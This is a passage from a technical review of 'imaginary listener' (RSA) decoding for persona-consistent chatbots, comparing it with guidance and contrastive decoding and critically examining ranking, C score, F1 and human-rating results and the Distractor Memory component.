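The proof shows that more rounds raise the combined quantity. Other researchers had conjectured that more rounds also always raise the expected utility, but the speaker's updates can lower it, since the speaker may give up some utility for entropy. The listener's updates never lower it. In simulations with three words and three meanings, more rounds raised utility at α = 1.2 and lowered it at α = 0.9. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that α = 1 is the turning point when all meanings are equally likely, words cost the same, there are as many words as meanings, and every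 word fits every meaning at least slightly.

A persona chatbot meets few of these conditions, so α = 1 has no special status for it. It has thousands of tokens for three personas, stops after one speaker step, and has a base speaker, S0. Expanding the KL term turns the chatbot's objective into entropy plus α times a utility in which each token has a cost of −(1/α) log S0. This cost is higher for less probable tokens, and the theorem doesn't cover such costs.

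The chatbot's rule is closer to a variant that Zaslavsky and colleagues derived from rate-distortion theory, the study of how to compress information with limited loss. The two objectives have the same form, except that the variant penalizes the speaker for departing from its own average word frequencies across all meanings, while the chatbot's objective penalizes departing from the base speaker under one persona.

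On data from a human reference game, the best versions of RSA and the variant had correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 with people's answers. Both models generally fitted worse after the first few rounds. Wang and Demberg found that extra layers act like a higher α. This is compatible with the theory, because their toxicity tests used α values far above 1, where more rounds tend to increase utility in the simple game.

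A follow-up by the same group shows what can happen without a strong tie to ordinary usage. Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*, tested speakers that had to name one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The RSA speaker said "blue" for a colour that a person called "gray". Hu and colleagues think this was because "blue" widened the margin from the other two colours. The RSA speaker matched people's word choices less often than the base speaker did, even though α was only 1.17. Its cost term reflected how common a word was, not how naturally the word described the colour.

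### Contrastive decoding and guidance

Other methods for steering language models use nearly the same formula. Krause and colleagues multiply a language model's next-token probability by a classifier's probability for the desired class, raised to a power ω. This is Equation 2 with ω in place of α. Their classifier, like the imaginary listener, applies Bayes' rule to the probabilities of the text under the desired class and under its opposite. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they train a separate, smaller model to supply those probabilities.

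*Classifier-free guidance* is a further relative. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, run a language model with and without the user's prompt and exaggerate the difference. They can also replace the empty prompt with a "negative prompt" to steer away from, which plays the part of a distractor persona. With c as the prompt, c̄ as the negative prompt and γ as the strength, each token's score is

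$$\log P(w\mid\bar c)+\gamma\,\big(\log P(w\mid c)-\log P(w\mid\bar c)\big)$$

When the listener strongly favours the distractor, L0 is approximately proportional to the ratio of the two probabilities raised to the power β, and the persona method (Equation 2) reduces to the guidance formula with γ = 1 + αβ. In general, the local strength is 1 + αβ(1 − L0), so the guidance weakens as the listener comes to favour the persona over the distractor. Neither paper states this link, which follows from comparing the formulas.

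Guidance does not take into account how clearly the reply has already expressed the persona, so in the hair example it always needs a γ of about 1.58 to prefer "blonde". *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) uses a similar contrast in current models, with one prompt for the desired persona and another for the default assistant.

Constant pressure has its own risk, because a token that is absurd under both prompts can still have a huge ratio. Li, Holtzman and colleagues met this problem in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which favours tokens that are much more likely under a large model than under a small one. They interpret the large model as a knowledgeable speaker and the small one as a less informed listener. In a sentence about Barack Obama's birth, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model, but a higher ratio than the correct "1961". Li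 and colleagues therefore discard every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a similar threshold to classifier-free guidance.

The persona method already has some protection against improbable tokens, because the listener's probability can't exceed 1. With two personas and a uniform prior, a token as improbable as "NetMessage" could beat a neutral token with a probability of 0.1 only if α were about 25 or more.

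A threshold would make larger values of α safer, but it could also remove the words the method is meant to make more likely. If "brown" and "blonde" were candidates for the same place in a sentence, with the probabilities from Kim and colleagues' real example (about 6% and 0.2%), the one-tenth rule would discard "blonde" before the listener could raise its probability.

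## Ranking tests: does the chatbot prefer replies that fit its persona?

How much an imaginary listener helps depends on the probabilities a real chatbot assigns to real sentences. Ranking tests measure those probabilities directly. Researchers give the chatbot a persona, a conversation and a list of possible next replies, then check which reply it rates as most likely, without having it write one.

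### The Dialogue NLI evaluation set

Kim and colleagues used a ranking test that Welleck and colleagues built from PersonaChat. The test has 542 dialogues with 31 candidate replies each: the person's actual reply, ten that entail a sentence in the persona, ten that contradict one, and ten neutral ones.

To sort the candidates automatically, Welleck and colleagues first had workers summarise each persona sentence as a *triple*, such as (i, have_pet, dog) for "I have a pet dog". If a chat message from someone with that persona sentence contained the triple's last item or closely resembled the sentence, a program gave the message the same triple. For the ranking test, the researchers chose real replies whose triple matched a sentence in the speaker's persona. They used other messages with the same triple as the entailing candidates, and messages with a conflicting triple, such as (i, not_have,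 dog), as the contradicting ones. They drew the neutral candidates at random.

This shortcut produces some wrong labels. Welleck and colleagues had three people check each of 16,500 sentence pairs labelled from triples, and a majority agreed with the label for only 75% of the pairs. Agreement was 66% for the largest group of contradictions between a reply and a persona sentence, in which the two triples differ in one item, such as "short" and "tall". In the copy of the training data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, "i had a tough childhood" is labelled as entailing a sentence about being a stay-at-home mom, because both sentences carry the triple for "married". The ranking test relies on the same triples, so readers would probably not see some of its contradictions as contradictions.

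The chatbot ranks the candidates by perplexity, lowest first. Perplexity averages over tokens, so long replies aren't at a disadvantage. The pragmatic speaker computes perplexity from the reweighted probabilities (S1) instead of the base speaker's (S0).

The main measures depend only on which candidate the chatbot ranks first. Hits@1 is how often that candidate is the real reply, Entail@1 is how often it is one of the ten entailing candidates, and Contradict@1 is how often it is one of the ten contradicting ones. Picking at random would give 3.2% for Hits@1 and 32.3% for each of the other two.

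### Contradictions in first place

Kim and colleagues tested three chatbots that were among the best on PersonaChat at the time. ControlSeq2Seq is an older type of neural network trained on Twitter conversations. TransferTransfo, built on the first GPT model, won the automatic evaluation in a 2018 competition. Blender was the leading open-domain chatbot when it came out in 2020, and Kim and colleagues used its 90-million-parameter version. All three are tiny by current standards, and the results apply to chatbots of that period.

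Without an imaginary listener, the three chatbots ranked a contradiction first in 46.3%, 46.5% and 42.4% of the dialogues, well above the 32.3% that random picking would give. They ranked an entailing candidate first in only 26% to 28%, which is below chance.

Kim and colleagues traced the problem to the gap in average perplexity between the contradicting words (106.7) and the matching words in the human replies (280.1). Part of this gap arose because they compared the best-ranked of ten contradictions with a single human reply that ranked below it. Contradictions chosen this way were bound to contain fairly predictable words.

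Their example of the blonde persona also suggests that the contradicting word is only part of the explanation. The human reply was "I have really short hair and it is blonde", and the contradiction ranked above it was "What color is your hair? Mine is brown". The perplexities of the individual words give a perplexity of about 12.2 for the whole human reply and about 4.6 for the contradiction. Even if the chatbot had given "blonde" a probability of 1, the human reply would still have ranked lower, with a perplexity of 6.1. Words like "really" and "have" were hard to predict, whereas almost everything after "What color" was easy. With its own word probabilities unchanged, the human reply would have ranked higher only if "brown" had a probability of about 1 in 100,000 instead of 6%. Contradict@1 therefore reflects how predictable the candidates are in general, as well as how well the chatbot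 uses its persona.

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) found the same weakness in a chatbot trained on Reddit discussions. The researchers gave the chatbot one sentence from Dialogue NLI and measured the perplexity of possible next sentences, where lower perplexity means more likely. Contradictions averaged 12.5 and neutral sentences 36.7. Between a contradiction and a neutral sentence, the chatbot rated the neutral one as more likely only 18% of the time. With a full conversation as context, this rose to 37%.

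Li, Roller and colleagues think this happens because a contradiction often repeats many words from the sentence it contradicts. Kim and colleagues' data weakly support this explanation. On ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, their top-ranked contradictions scored 16.3 against the persona, compared with 15.7 for the human replies.

### What the imaginary listener changes

Ranking by perplexity puts the most likely reply first. The listener also compares personas, and an example from Li, Roller and colleagues shows why this can help. After the sentence "I do not like running though", their chatbot gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so the contradictory reply ranked first. After "I do like running though", the perplexities were 26.2 and 42.8 respectively.

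"I love running" is about equally likely in both cases, but "I despise running" is much more likely from someone who dislikes running. Suppose each reply is four tokens long and a listener with β = 1 must decide which of the two earlier sentences the speaker said. The listener would assign the right one a probability of 81% after "I despise running", but only 53% after "I love running". If the pragmatic speaker scores each reply as a single unit, an α of about 1.5 is enough to rank "I despise running" first. Li, Roller and colleagues didn't use a listener, but their chatbot's probabilities already contained the information a listener needs.

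Kim and colleagues tested the pragmatic speaker with random distractors and with learned ones, which a separately trained component selects for each dialogue. The table gives percentages of the 542 dialogues.

| Chatbot | Version | Hits@1 | Entail@1 | Contradict@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | Base speaker | 7.9 | 27.9 | 46.3 |
| | Pragmatic speaker, random distractors | 10.5 | 36.4 | 34.0 |
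| | Pragmatic speaker, learned distractors | 13.1 | 40.8 | 24.5 |
| TransferTransfo | Base speaker | 11.1 | 26.4 | 46.5 |
| | Pragmatic speaker, random distractors | 17.5 | 40.4 | 29.7 |
| | Pragmatic speaker, learned distractors | 18.8 | 45.8 | 19.7 |
| Blender | Base speaker | 18.8 | 27.3 | 42.4 |
| | Pragmatic speaker, random distractors | 21.8 | 38.0 | 30.6 |
| | Pragmatic speaker, learned distractors | 22.5 | 44.1 | 19.6 |
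| Random picking | | 3.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 |

The number of dialogues in which Blender ranked a contradiction first fell from 230 to 166 with random distractors and to 106 with learned ones. These drops are much larger than the sampling error, which is about two percentage points for each rate. But with random distractors, all three chatbots still ranked contradictions first about as often as they would by picking at random, and only the learned distractors brought the rate clearly below that level.

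Replies that fit the persona replaced most of the contradictions that the method removed from first place. Neutral replies, which have nothing to do with the persona, came first in 11.5% of dialogues with Blender's base speaker and 13.8% with learned distractors.

The effect is strong largely because α is high in these tests, at 8. At that value, a word that points to a distractor can lose enough weight to make even an otherwise predictable reply rank low, like the one with "brown".

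In their workshop paper, Kim and colleagues ran the same test on a fourth chatbot, Lost in Conversation. Its Contradict@1 started even higher, at 54.1%, and fell to 30.8% with random distractors and 24.5% with learned ones.

Kim and colleagues found a different pattern with the version that uses the chatbot's earlier replies in place of the persona. It raised Blender's Hits@1 from 18.8% to 32.7%, well above the 22.5% in the table, and lowered Contradict@1 to 26.4%, but hardly changed Entail@1. This is probably because the real reply belongs to the same conversation as the earlier replies, while the entailing candidates usually come from other people's chats and match only one fact.

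### Comparison with an NLI model

Welleck and colleagues had already tried a more direct remedy, which is to have an NLI model compare every candidate with every persona sentence and push down those that contradict one. If s is a candidate's original score, where higher is better, the new score is

$$s' = s - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c$$

Here s₁ and sₖ are the scores of the candidates in first and k-th place, and c is the NLI model's confidence that the candidate contradicts the persona (0 if it predicts no contradiction). Welleck and colleagues set λ to 1 and k to 10, so if c was 1 for the top candidate, its score dropped to that of the tenth.

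Kim and colleagues added this kind of reranking to their three chatbots, with and without the imaginary listener.

| Chatbot | Measure | Listener with learned distractors | NLI model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | Contradict@1 | 24.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| | Hits@1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 14.4 |
| TransferTransfo | Contradict@1 | 19.7 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| | Hits@1 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 21.4 |
| Blender | Contradict@1 | 19.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
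| | Hits@1 | 22.5 | 24.9 | 26.6 |

The NLI model is better at removing contradictions, leaving between a third and a half as many as the listener does. It has an advantage in this test because it learned from labels based on the same triples that define the contradicting candidates. It would probably do worse on conversations unlike PersonaChat.

Using both the listener and the NLI model gives the best result on every measure, but for Blender the drop in contradictions from 6.0% to 5.7% is only about two dialogues. TransferTransfo gains more, with contradictions falling from 53 dialogues to 29. The listener improves Entail@1 more consistently, raising it by 3.5 to 10.2 points over the NLI model alone.

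Kim and colleagues emphasise that their method has a higher Hits@1 than the NLI model for ControlSeq2Seq and TransferTransfo, despite using no consistency labels. Their method leads by about two dialogues for ControlSeq2Seq and nine for TransferTransfo, but the NLI model leads by thirteen for Blender. Kim and colleagues also chose α and β based on Hits@1 on Dialogue NLI, which favours their method on this measure. The two methods look roughly equal here. Hits@1 is also a poor measure of an NLI model's ability, since the model has no basis for ranking the real reply above ten others that state the same fact.

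### From ranking to conversation

Ranking tests are good for comparing versions of a chatbot, because every version scores the same sentences, but they are a poor guide to how often a chatbot contradicts itself in conversation. Nearly a third of the candidate replies contradict the persona by design, and the chatbot might never produce any of them. The reply that ranked above the blonde one opens with "What", which had a probability of 1.6%, followed by "color", at 1.0%, so a chatbot that always picks the most probable token would almost certainly have said something else.

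Welleck and colleagues tested their reranker in a ranking test and in live conversation, using a chatbot that selects its replies from existing messages. In the three parts of the ranking test, reranking reduced Contradict@1 from 32.5% to 9.0% for possessions and family, from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes and dislikes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% for personal attributes. They also had people hold 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and mark every reply that contradicted the persona or an earlier reply. Reranking reduced the share of marked replies from 23% to 19%, or from 25% to 16% after a correction for how strict each person was. It helped much less in live conversation than in the first two parts of the ranking test.

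The results also depend on how the chatbot scores the candidate replies. In a PersonaChat test with 20 candidates, Kim and colleagues measured a Hits@1 of 16.2% for TransferTransfo when it ranked them by perplexity. *Learning to Memorize Entailment and Discourse Relations for Persona-Consistent Dialogues* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists 82.1% for the same chatbot. TransferTransfo was also trained to pick the real reply from a set of wrong ones, and the higher figure is consistent with scoring candidates that way. A chatbot that ranks replies badly by perplexity may therefore still pick a good one when it uses a different scoring method.

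To study contradictions that chatbots produce themselves, researchers need records of real conversations. Nie and colleagues included 764 dialogues between people and chatbots in DECODE, a dataset for detecting contradictions. The dataset is available through ParlAI, a software platform for dialogue research.

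## Generation tests and human ratings: what happens to the replies

A chatbot that ranks ready-made replies well may still write poor ones, so Kim and colleagues also had their three chatbots write replies to PersonaChat messages from the validation conversations of ConvAI2, a 2018 competition. Each chatbot received the persona and the conversation so far and wrote one reply, with α set to 2.

The evaluation used four measures. For the C score, an NLI model compares the reply with each persona sentence, gives 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction, and adds up the results. F1 measures word overlap between the chatbot's reply and the reply a person wrote at that point. If p is the share of the chatbot's words that appear in the human reply, and r is the share of the human's words that appear in the chatbot's reply, F1 is 2pr/(p + r), usually multiplied by 100. The other two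 measures, Hits@1 (here with 19 random wrong replies) and the perplexity of the human reply, don't involve the chatbot's own replies.

| Chatbot | Version | C score | F1 | Hits@1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | Base speaker | 0.45 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 22.9 |
| | Random distractors | 0.54 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 23.9 |
| | Learned distractors | 0.55 | 17.1 | 16.7 | 23.9 |
| TransferTransfo | Base speaker | 0.86 | 19.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
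| | Random distractors | 0.96 | 19.4 | 17.5 | 19.1 |
| | Learned distractors | 0.97 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 19.1 |
| Blender | Base speaker | 0.85 | 19.5 | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| | Random distractors | 0.93 | 19.7 | 28.8 | 13.2 |
| | Learned distractors | 0.95 | 19.8 | 29.1 | 13.2 |

The C score rises by about 0.10 for every chatbot. This is equivalent to one reply in ten supporting one more persona sentence, or one in twenty supporting a sentence it previously contradicted. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because the validation set has 7,801 replies. If scores vary by about one point from reply to reply, each average has a standard error of about 0.01.

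Perplexity gets worse. For Blender, the typical probability of a word in the human reply falls from 8.3% to 7.6%. Kim and colleagues consider this natural, since the base speaker learned to predict human replies and the listener changes its predictions. Hits@1 still improves, presumably because the 19 wrong replies come from other conversations and often suit other personas, so the listener lowers their probabilities more than that of the human reply.

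Perplexity rose more in the earlier workshop paper. Kim and colleagues raised TransferTransfo's C score from 0.84 to 0.99 there, but its perplexity went from 17.8 to 22.5. For Lost in Conversation, the C score rose from 0.41 to 0.50, perplexity rose from 18.6 to 23.3, and F1 fell from 21.1 to 20.6. Random distractors gave nearly the same perplexities, so the choice of distractors doesn't explain the later paper's smaller increases, but different values of α or β might. The later paper also leaves out Lost in Conversation, the only chatbot with a clear drop in F1.

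### Problems with F1

The small F1 gains in the table are weak evidence of better replies. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that a program could score 20.5 on the validation set by answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like", a meaningless string of frequent words. That score is higher than any chatbot's in the table, with or without a listener.

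Kim and colleagues also used F1 on PersonaChat to choose among 90 combinations of α, β and the number of personas. They describe no separate data for this choice. In *Score Before You Speak*, Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025) also report results on the validation set, because the competition's test set isn't public, but they set aside a tenth of the training data for tuning. If Kim and colleagues tuned and tested on the same conversations, picking the best of 90 combinations could by itself produce an F1 gain of 0.1 to 0.3.

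Another weakness of F1 is that it treats one human reply as the only right answer. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, illustrate this with the sentence "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year." Changing "Yes" to "No" still gives an F1 of 88.9, because eight of the nine words match. In another example, a sensible paraphrase scores 0 because it shares no words with the human reply.

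Zhang and Traum also had two people and two language models rate replies in 20 ConvAI2 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The two people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with each other, but only 0.09 and 0.19 with F1. LAPDOG, a system that adds retrieved stories to the persona, had a higher F1 than the same kind of model without stories (18.1 against 17.2), but the people gave it a lower average rating (2.45 against 2.83). This is weak evidence on its own, because the difference in ratings wasn't statistically significant and one of the two raters was an author of the study, but it fits with the success of the nonsense reply.

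### What raises the C score

The C score is more relevant to consistency, but a higher score isn't always better. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* and found that human replies in PersonaChat scored only 0.33. TransferTransfo and Blender score about 0.85 by the same NLI model, and adding a listener raises this to about 0.96. The comparison is rough because the conversations differ, but these chatbots seem to bring up their personas far more than people do, and the listener makes them do so even more.

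However, the human score may be too low. Human judges for *Generate, Delete and Rewrite* (2020) found that 65.4% of a sample of human replies expressed persona information. One possible reason for the gap is that PersonaChat's workers tended to express their personas indirectly, which an NLI model may miss because indirect expression is much harder to recognise as entailment than a copied phrase.

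Lin and colleagues argue that the C score is meaningful because it agrees with human ratings of consistency. The agreement is good but not perfect. Among the four sources of replies they compared, human replies came first and their own method second on both measures, but the order of the other two differed.

A chatbot can also have a high C score while writing badly. *PersonaPKT* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared eight ways of training a chatbot on PersonaChat. The version with the highest C score, 0.28, had an F1 of 9.4, while the other seven had F1s between 16 and 19. F1 is too crude to separate similar chatbots, but a gap that large probably means the replies were much worse.

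Adding up the labels can also hide contradictions. A reply that supports two persona sentences and contradicts a third scores 1, the same as a reply that supports one and contradicts none. Jun and Lee (2025) therefore report the proportion of contradictions separately in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*. They had four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, write conversations between characters with negative personas and between characters with positive ones.

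| Model | C score, negative personas | C score, positive personas | Contradictions, negative personas | Contradictions, positive personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.444 | 0.428 | 14.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.520 | 0.452 | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.778 | 0.595 | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.423 | 0.465 | 13.6% | 7.6% |

For three of the four models, the conversations with the higher C score also had more contradictions. Jun and Lee attribute this to the models overusing the negative personas, which produced both more entailments and more contradictions.

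Kim and colleagues report only the total, so their gain of 0.10 could come from fewer contradictions, from more statements about the persona, or from both. A drop in contradictions is plausible given the ranking tests, but the generation results don't confirm it.

Researchers still use the C score. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) reports it using an NLI model that is 84.1% accurate on PersonaChat. The model that Lin and colleagues trained and Kim and colleagues reused is 88.4% accurate. The NLI model's errors matter less when comparing two versions of one chatbot, unless it makes more mistakes on one version's style of reply.

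### The human study

Human raters avoid some of these problems. Kim and colleagues had three online workers rate each of TransferTransfo's replies to 250 test examples, with and without the listener. The workers could see the persona and the conversation. They scored each reply 1 if it was consistent with the persona, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it was a contradiction, and rated how engaging it was on a four-point scale. Kim and colleagues also calculated calibrated scores, which use a statistical model to correct for unusually strict or generous raters. The table gives standard errors in parentheses.

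| Measure | Base speaker | Pragmatic speaker, learned distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, raw | 0.53 (0.02) | 0.61 (0.02) |
| Consistency, calibrated | 0.44 (0.01) | 0.52 (0.01) |
| Engagingness, raw | 2.48 (0.03) | 2.55 (0.03) |
| Engagingness, calibrated | 2.48 (0.01) | 2.52 (0.01) |

The consistency gain of 0.08 is equivalent to eight ratings in a hundred moving up by one step. Given the published standard errors, it is unlikely to be chance, but those errors may be too small. A standard error of 0.02 is roughly what 750 independent ratings would give, whereas three people rating the same reply will often agree. If they always agreed, each version would have only 250 independent observations, and the raw gain would be less than two standard errors. Comparing the two versions message by message could be more precise, but Kim and colleagues don't report this.

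The evidence on engagingness is weaker. The raw gain of 0.07 is less than two standard errors even on the published figures, and the calibrated gain is only 0.04. The workshop paper describes the same ratings as showing a "more consistent and engaging" chatbot. The later paper says engagingness stayed at a similar level, which is the safer reading.

As with the C score, the average doesn't show how many replies contradicted the persona. A rise of 0.08 could mean that raters saw fewer contradictions, or that fewer replies were neutral and more mentioned the persona.

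The workers also didn't rate whether the reply made sense as an answer to the previous message. Some of the published replies from the imaginary listener method suggest that this rating would have been useful. Saggar and colleagues had raters score this separately when they tested a method that trains a chatbot on replies labelled by quality. On a three-point scale, relevance to the conversation rose from 2.35 to 2.61, and consistency with the persona rose from 2.58 to 2.86.

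### Replies that fit the persona but not the conversation

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the chatbot's persona owns a house in Florida and has worked for the same company for 15 years. The other person mentions being a recovering alcoholic. The base speaker says it is sorry to hear that, then contradicts its persona by claiming to be a retired professional athlete. When the listener is added, the chatbot replies "i work in a company and i'm a workaholic." This fits the persona but ignores what the other person just said. The human who wrote the original reply offered congratulations and didn't mention the persona.

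The equations make this kind of reply more likely. An expression of sympathy is about equally probable under every persona, so at the start of a reply, the equations can make a word that clearly identifies the persona up to nine times more probable relative to a sympathetic one.

Kim and colleagues print four such examples. In all four, the reply produced with the listener draws on the persona, while none of the human replies states a persona fact. Sometimes the persona blends in well, as when someone says that running clears their head and a chatbot whose persona likes shopping answers "shopping is a great way to clear my head." In another example, a high-school student hopes to become a professional soccer player, and the chatbot says twice that it works in construction. The base speaker did no better, saying it was a construction worker who was going to be a vet. Kim and colleagues selected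 these examples, so the set doesn't show how often each kind of reply occurs.

Chatbots without a listener already overused their personas. In ConvAI2, paid workers chatted briefly with each chatbot and then picked its persona out of two. Dinan and colleagues report that the workers chose correctly 98% of the time for TransferTransfo and 96% for human partners. But the workers rated TransferTransfo only 2.68 out of 4 for engagingness, compared with 3.48 for humans. Dinan and colleagues often saw chatbots repeat persona sentences almost word for word, and suggest that this makes the persona easy to detect but the conversation dull.

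These results raise doubts about how useful the imaginary listener is, since its purpose is to help a listener identify the persona. After a few turns, real listeners could already identify TransferTransfo's persona almost every time. But picking one persona out of two is easy, and a chatbot can be recognisable overall while still contradicting one of its persona sentences.

### Consistency with earlier replies

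Kim and colleagues also tested Blender with the chatbot's earlier replies in place of the persona. On Dialogue NLI, this version greatly improved the ranking of the real reply. The generation results were much weaker. The C score in this test compares each new reply with the conversation instead of the persona, which is why Blender's starting score on PersonaChat is lower than before.

| Dataset | Version | C score | F1 | Hits@1 | Perplexity |
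|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | Base speaker | 0.57 | 19.5 | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| | Listener hears earlier replies | 0.58 | 19.9 | 30.5 | 13.5 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Base speaker | 0.47 | 20.5 | 32.6 | 14.7 |
| | Listener hears earlier replies | 0.50 | 20.6 | 34.2 | 15.4 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the method improves consistency on all three datasets. On PersonaChat, however, the C score rises by only 0.01, which could easily be chance. The gain of 0.03 on EmpatheticDialogues is larger, but the NLI model was trained on PersonaChat sentences and may be less accurate on stories about emotional experiences. The clearest improvement is in Hits@1, which measures whether the chatbot recognises the reply that belongs to a conversation. A chatbot can do this and still contradict itself when it writes its own replies.

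### One reply at a time

All of these tests judge single replies to conversations between two people. Even the "earlier replies" in the last table came from a human. The chatbot never has to stay consistent with something it made up a few turns before, like the bot's claim to be a stay-at-home mom.

Dinan and colleagues found that even the best chatbots in ConvAI2's live chats often failed to stay consistent over a few turns. One claimed to be a professional runner and then said "i'm not very athletic".

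The competition also showed that the system with the best score on a single-reply measure can differ from the one people prefer. TransferTransfo had the best F1 on the hidden test set, 19.5 against 17.8 for Lost in Conversation, but people who chatted with the systems rated Lost in Conversation higher, 3.11 to 2.68. Dinan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to TransferTransfo asking too many questions, though each question might have seemed fine on its own. In 100 conversations, it began a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans.

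The imaginary listener could cause a similar problem. It starts every reply undecided between the personas, so it pushes the chatbot to identify itself again, even if the chatbot has already mentioned the cats many times. Kim and colleagues didn't test the method in live conversation, where raters could have noticed the repetition and any contradictions between replies.

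## Experiments that vary the distractors and the listener's memory

The probability that the imaginary listener assigns to the true persona depends on the distractors, which are the other personas in the world. The word "cats" helps identify a persona with five cats if the distractors keep dogs, but not if one of them also keeps cats. A distractor with no mention of pets gives little or no correction.

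Shen and colleagues measured this dependence in a system that described a restaurant from a list of facts. The distractor was a second list of facts. In one experiment, they removed a single fact from the distractor and counted how often the description then contained that fact word for word.

| Fact missing from the distractor | Base speaker mentions it | Pragmatic speaker mentions it |
|---|---|---|
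| Family-friendly or not | 50% | 57% |
| Type of place | 98% | 100% |
| Food | 88% | 100% |
| Price range | 91% | 98% |
| Area | 96% | 98% |
| Customer rating | 90% | 95% |

The distractor steers what the system writes about, though not very precisely. Each fact came up more often when it set the restaurant apart from the distractor. But removing the customer rating from the distractor also lowered mentions of the area from 96% to 91%, and removing the family-friendly fact raised mentions of the customer rating as much as removing the rating itself did. Shen and colleagues suspect that these last two facts are correlated in the training data.

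Shen and colleagues could make distractors by editing a short list of facts. A persona chatbot normally takes its distractors from other people's personas, and PersonaChat has 1,155 personas for training. Kim and colleagues found that performance varied a lot with the choice of distractors, so they trained a component to choose them.

### How the Distractor Memory works

The Distractor Memory is a lookup table that records which persona worked well as a distractor in which kind of conversation. Kim and colleagues adapted it from a design in *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (Kaiser, Roy and colleagues, 2017), which was meant to help neural networks remember examples that had appeared only once or twice, such as the German spelling of "Dostoevsky" in a translation system.

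Kim and colleagues first label each training dialogue with the distractor persona that most helps the pragmatic speaker favour the human-written reply. They do this separately for each chatbot, which makes sense because the listener's judgements come from the chatbot's own probabilities.

The table has 16,000 slots, or about 14 for every training persona. Each slot holds a key (a list of 768 numbers that represents a conversation), a value (the index of a persona) and an age. To search the table, BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, encodes the current conversation and the chatbot's persona together as a query. Queries and keys are all vectors of length 1, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists.

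The training loss compares two keys:

$$\text{loss}=\max\big(0,\;\; q\cdot K^{-}-q\cdot K^{+}+m\big)$$

Here q is the query, K⁺ is the nearest key that has the labelled distractor as its value, and K⁻ is the nearest key with a different value. Kaiser and colleagues set the margin m to 0.1 in their experiments. If the query has a similarity of 0.75 to K⁺ and 0.80 to K⁻, the loss is 0.15, and training moves the query towards K⁺ and away from K⁻. The loss is zero once the query's similarity to K⁺ is at least 0.1 higher than its similarity to K⁻.

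The memory also changes after each example. If the nearest key already has the right value, the new key is the average of the old key and the query, rescaled to length 1, and the slot's age resets to zero. If it has the wrong value, the query and the correct label overwrite one of the oldest slots. All other slots age by one step. Similar conversations with the same best distractor therefore merge into one slot, and slots that no longer match anything are eventually overwritten.

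When the chatbot is in use, there is no human reply to label. The program encodes the conversation and persona, finds the nearest keys, and uses the personas stored with them as distractors. It reuses distractors that worked in similar situations rather than choosing personas by how much they resemble or differ from the chatbot's own.

### Six ways of choosing distractors

Kim and colleagues compared the memory with five other methods on the Dialogue NLI ranking test, using only ControlSeq2Seq, the weakest of their three chatbots. "Nearest" picks the training personas whose BERT encodings are most similar to the true persona's, and "farthest" picks the least similar. The BERT classifier predicts a persona's index from the conversation. The BERT ranker encodes the conversation and each persona separately, then picks the personas most similar to the conversation.

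| Distractors | Contradict@1 | Entail@1 | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor Memory | 28.2 | 36.0 | 11.1 |
| BERT ranker | 35.1 | 33.3 | 9.6 |
| Farthest | 35.4 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| BERT classifier | 35.6 | 33.6 | 9.2 |
| Nearest | 36.5 | 32.8 | 7.6 |
| Random | 37.6 | 32.8 | 8.5 |

The memory clearly works best. With it, ControlSeq2Seq ranked a contradiction first in 51 fewer of the 542 dialogues than with random distractors, and in 37 fewer than with the BERT ranker. It is also the only method here that brings Contradict@1 below 32.3%, the rate expected from random picking.

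The other five methods are hard to tell apart. Their Contradict@1 rates lie within 2.5 points of each other, and each rate has a sampling error of about two points. Kim and colleagues conclude from the "nearest" and "farthest" rows that dissimilar distractors work better, but the two rows differ by only about six dialogues on Contradict@1 and about ten on Hits@1.

Both methods may do badly because similarity between encodings mostly reflects what two personas are about, while a useful distractor has to be about the same thing and disagree. For a cat owner, the nearest persona may well be another cat owner, and the farthest may be a long-distance runner who never mentions animals. Someone who is allergic to cats would be a better distractor than either, but neither method selects for disagreement on the same topic.

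These results aren't directly comparable with the main ones because Kim and colleagues changed two settings. They used β = 0.5 and four distractors here, compared with β = 1 and two distractors in the main ranking tests, and kept α at 8. ControlSeq2Seq did better in the main tests, with a Contradict@1 of 34.0% with random distractors and 24.5% with the memory. The lower β is a likely cause of the difference, since it weakens the listener's influence on each token, but this is a guess because the number of distractors also changed. The memory's advantage over random distractors is nearly the same, at 9.4 points here and 9.5 in the main tests.

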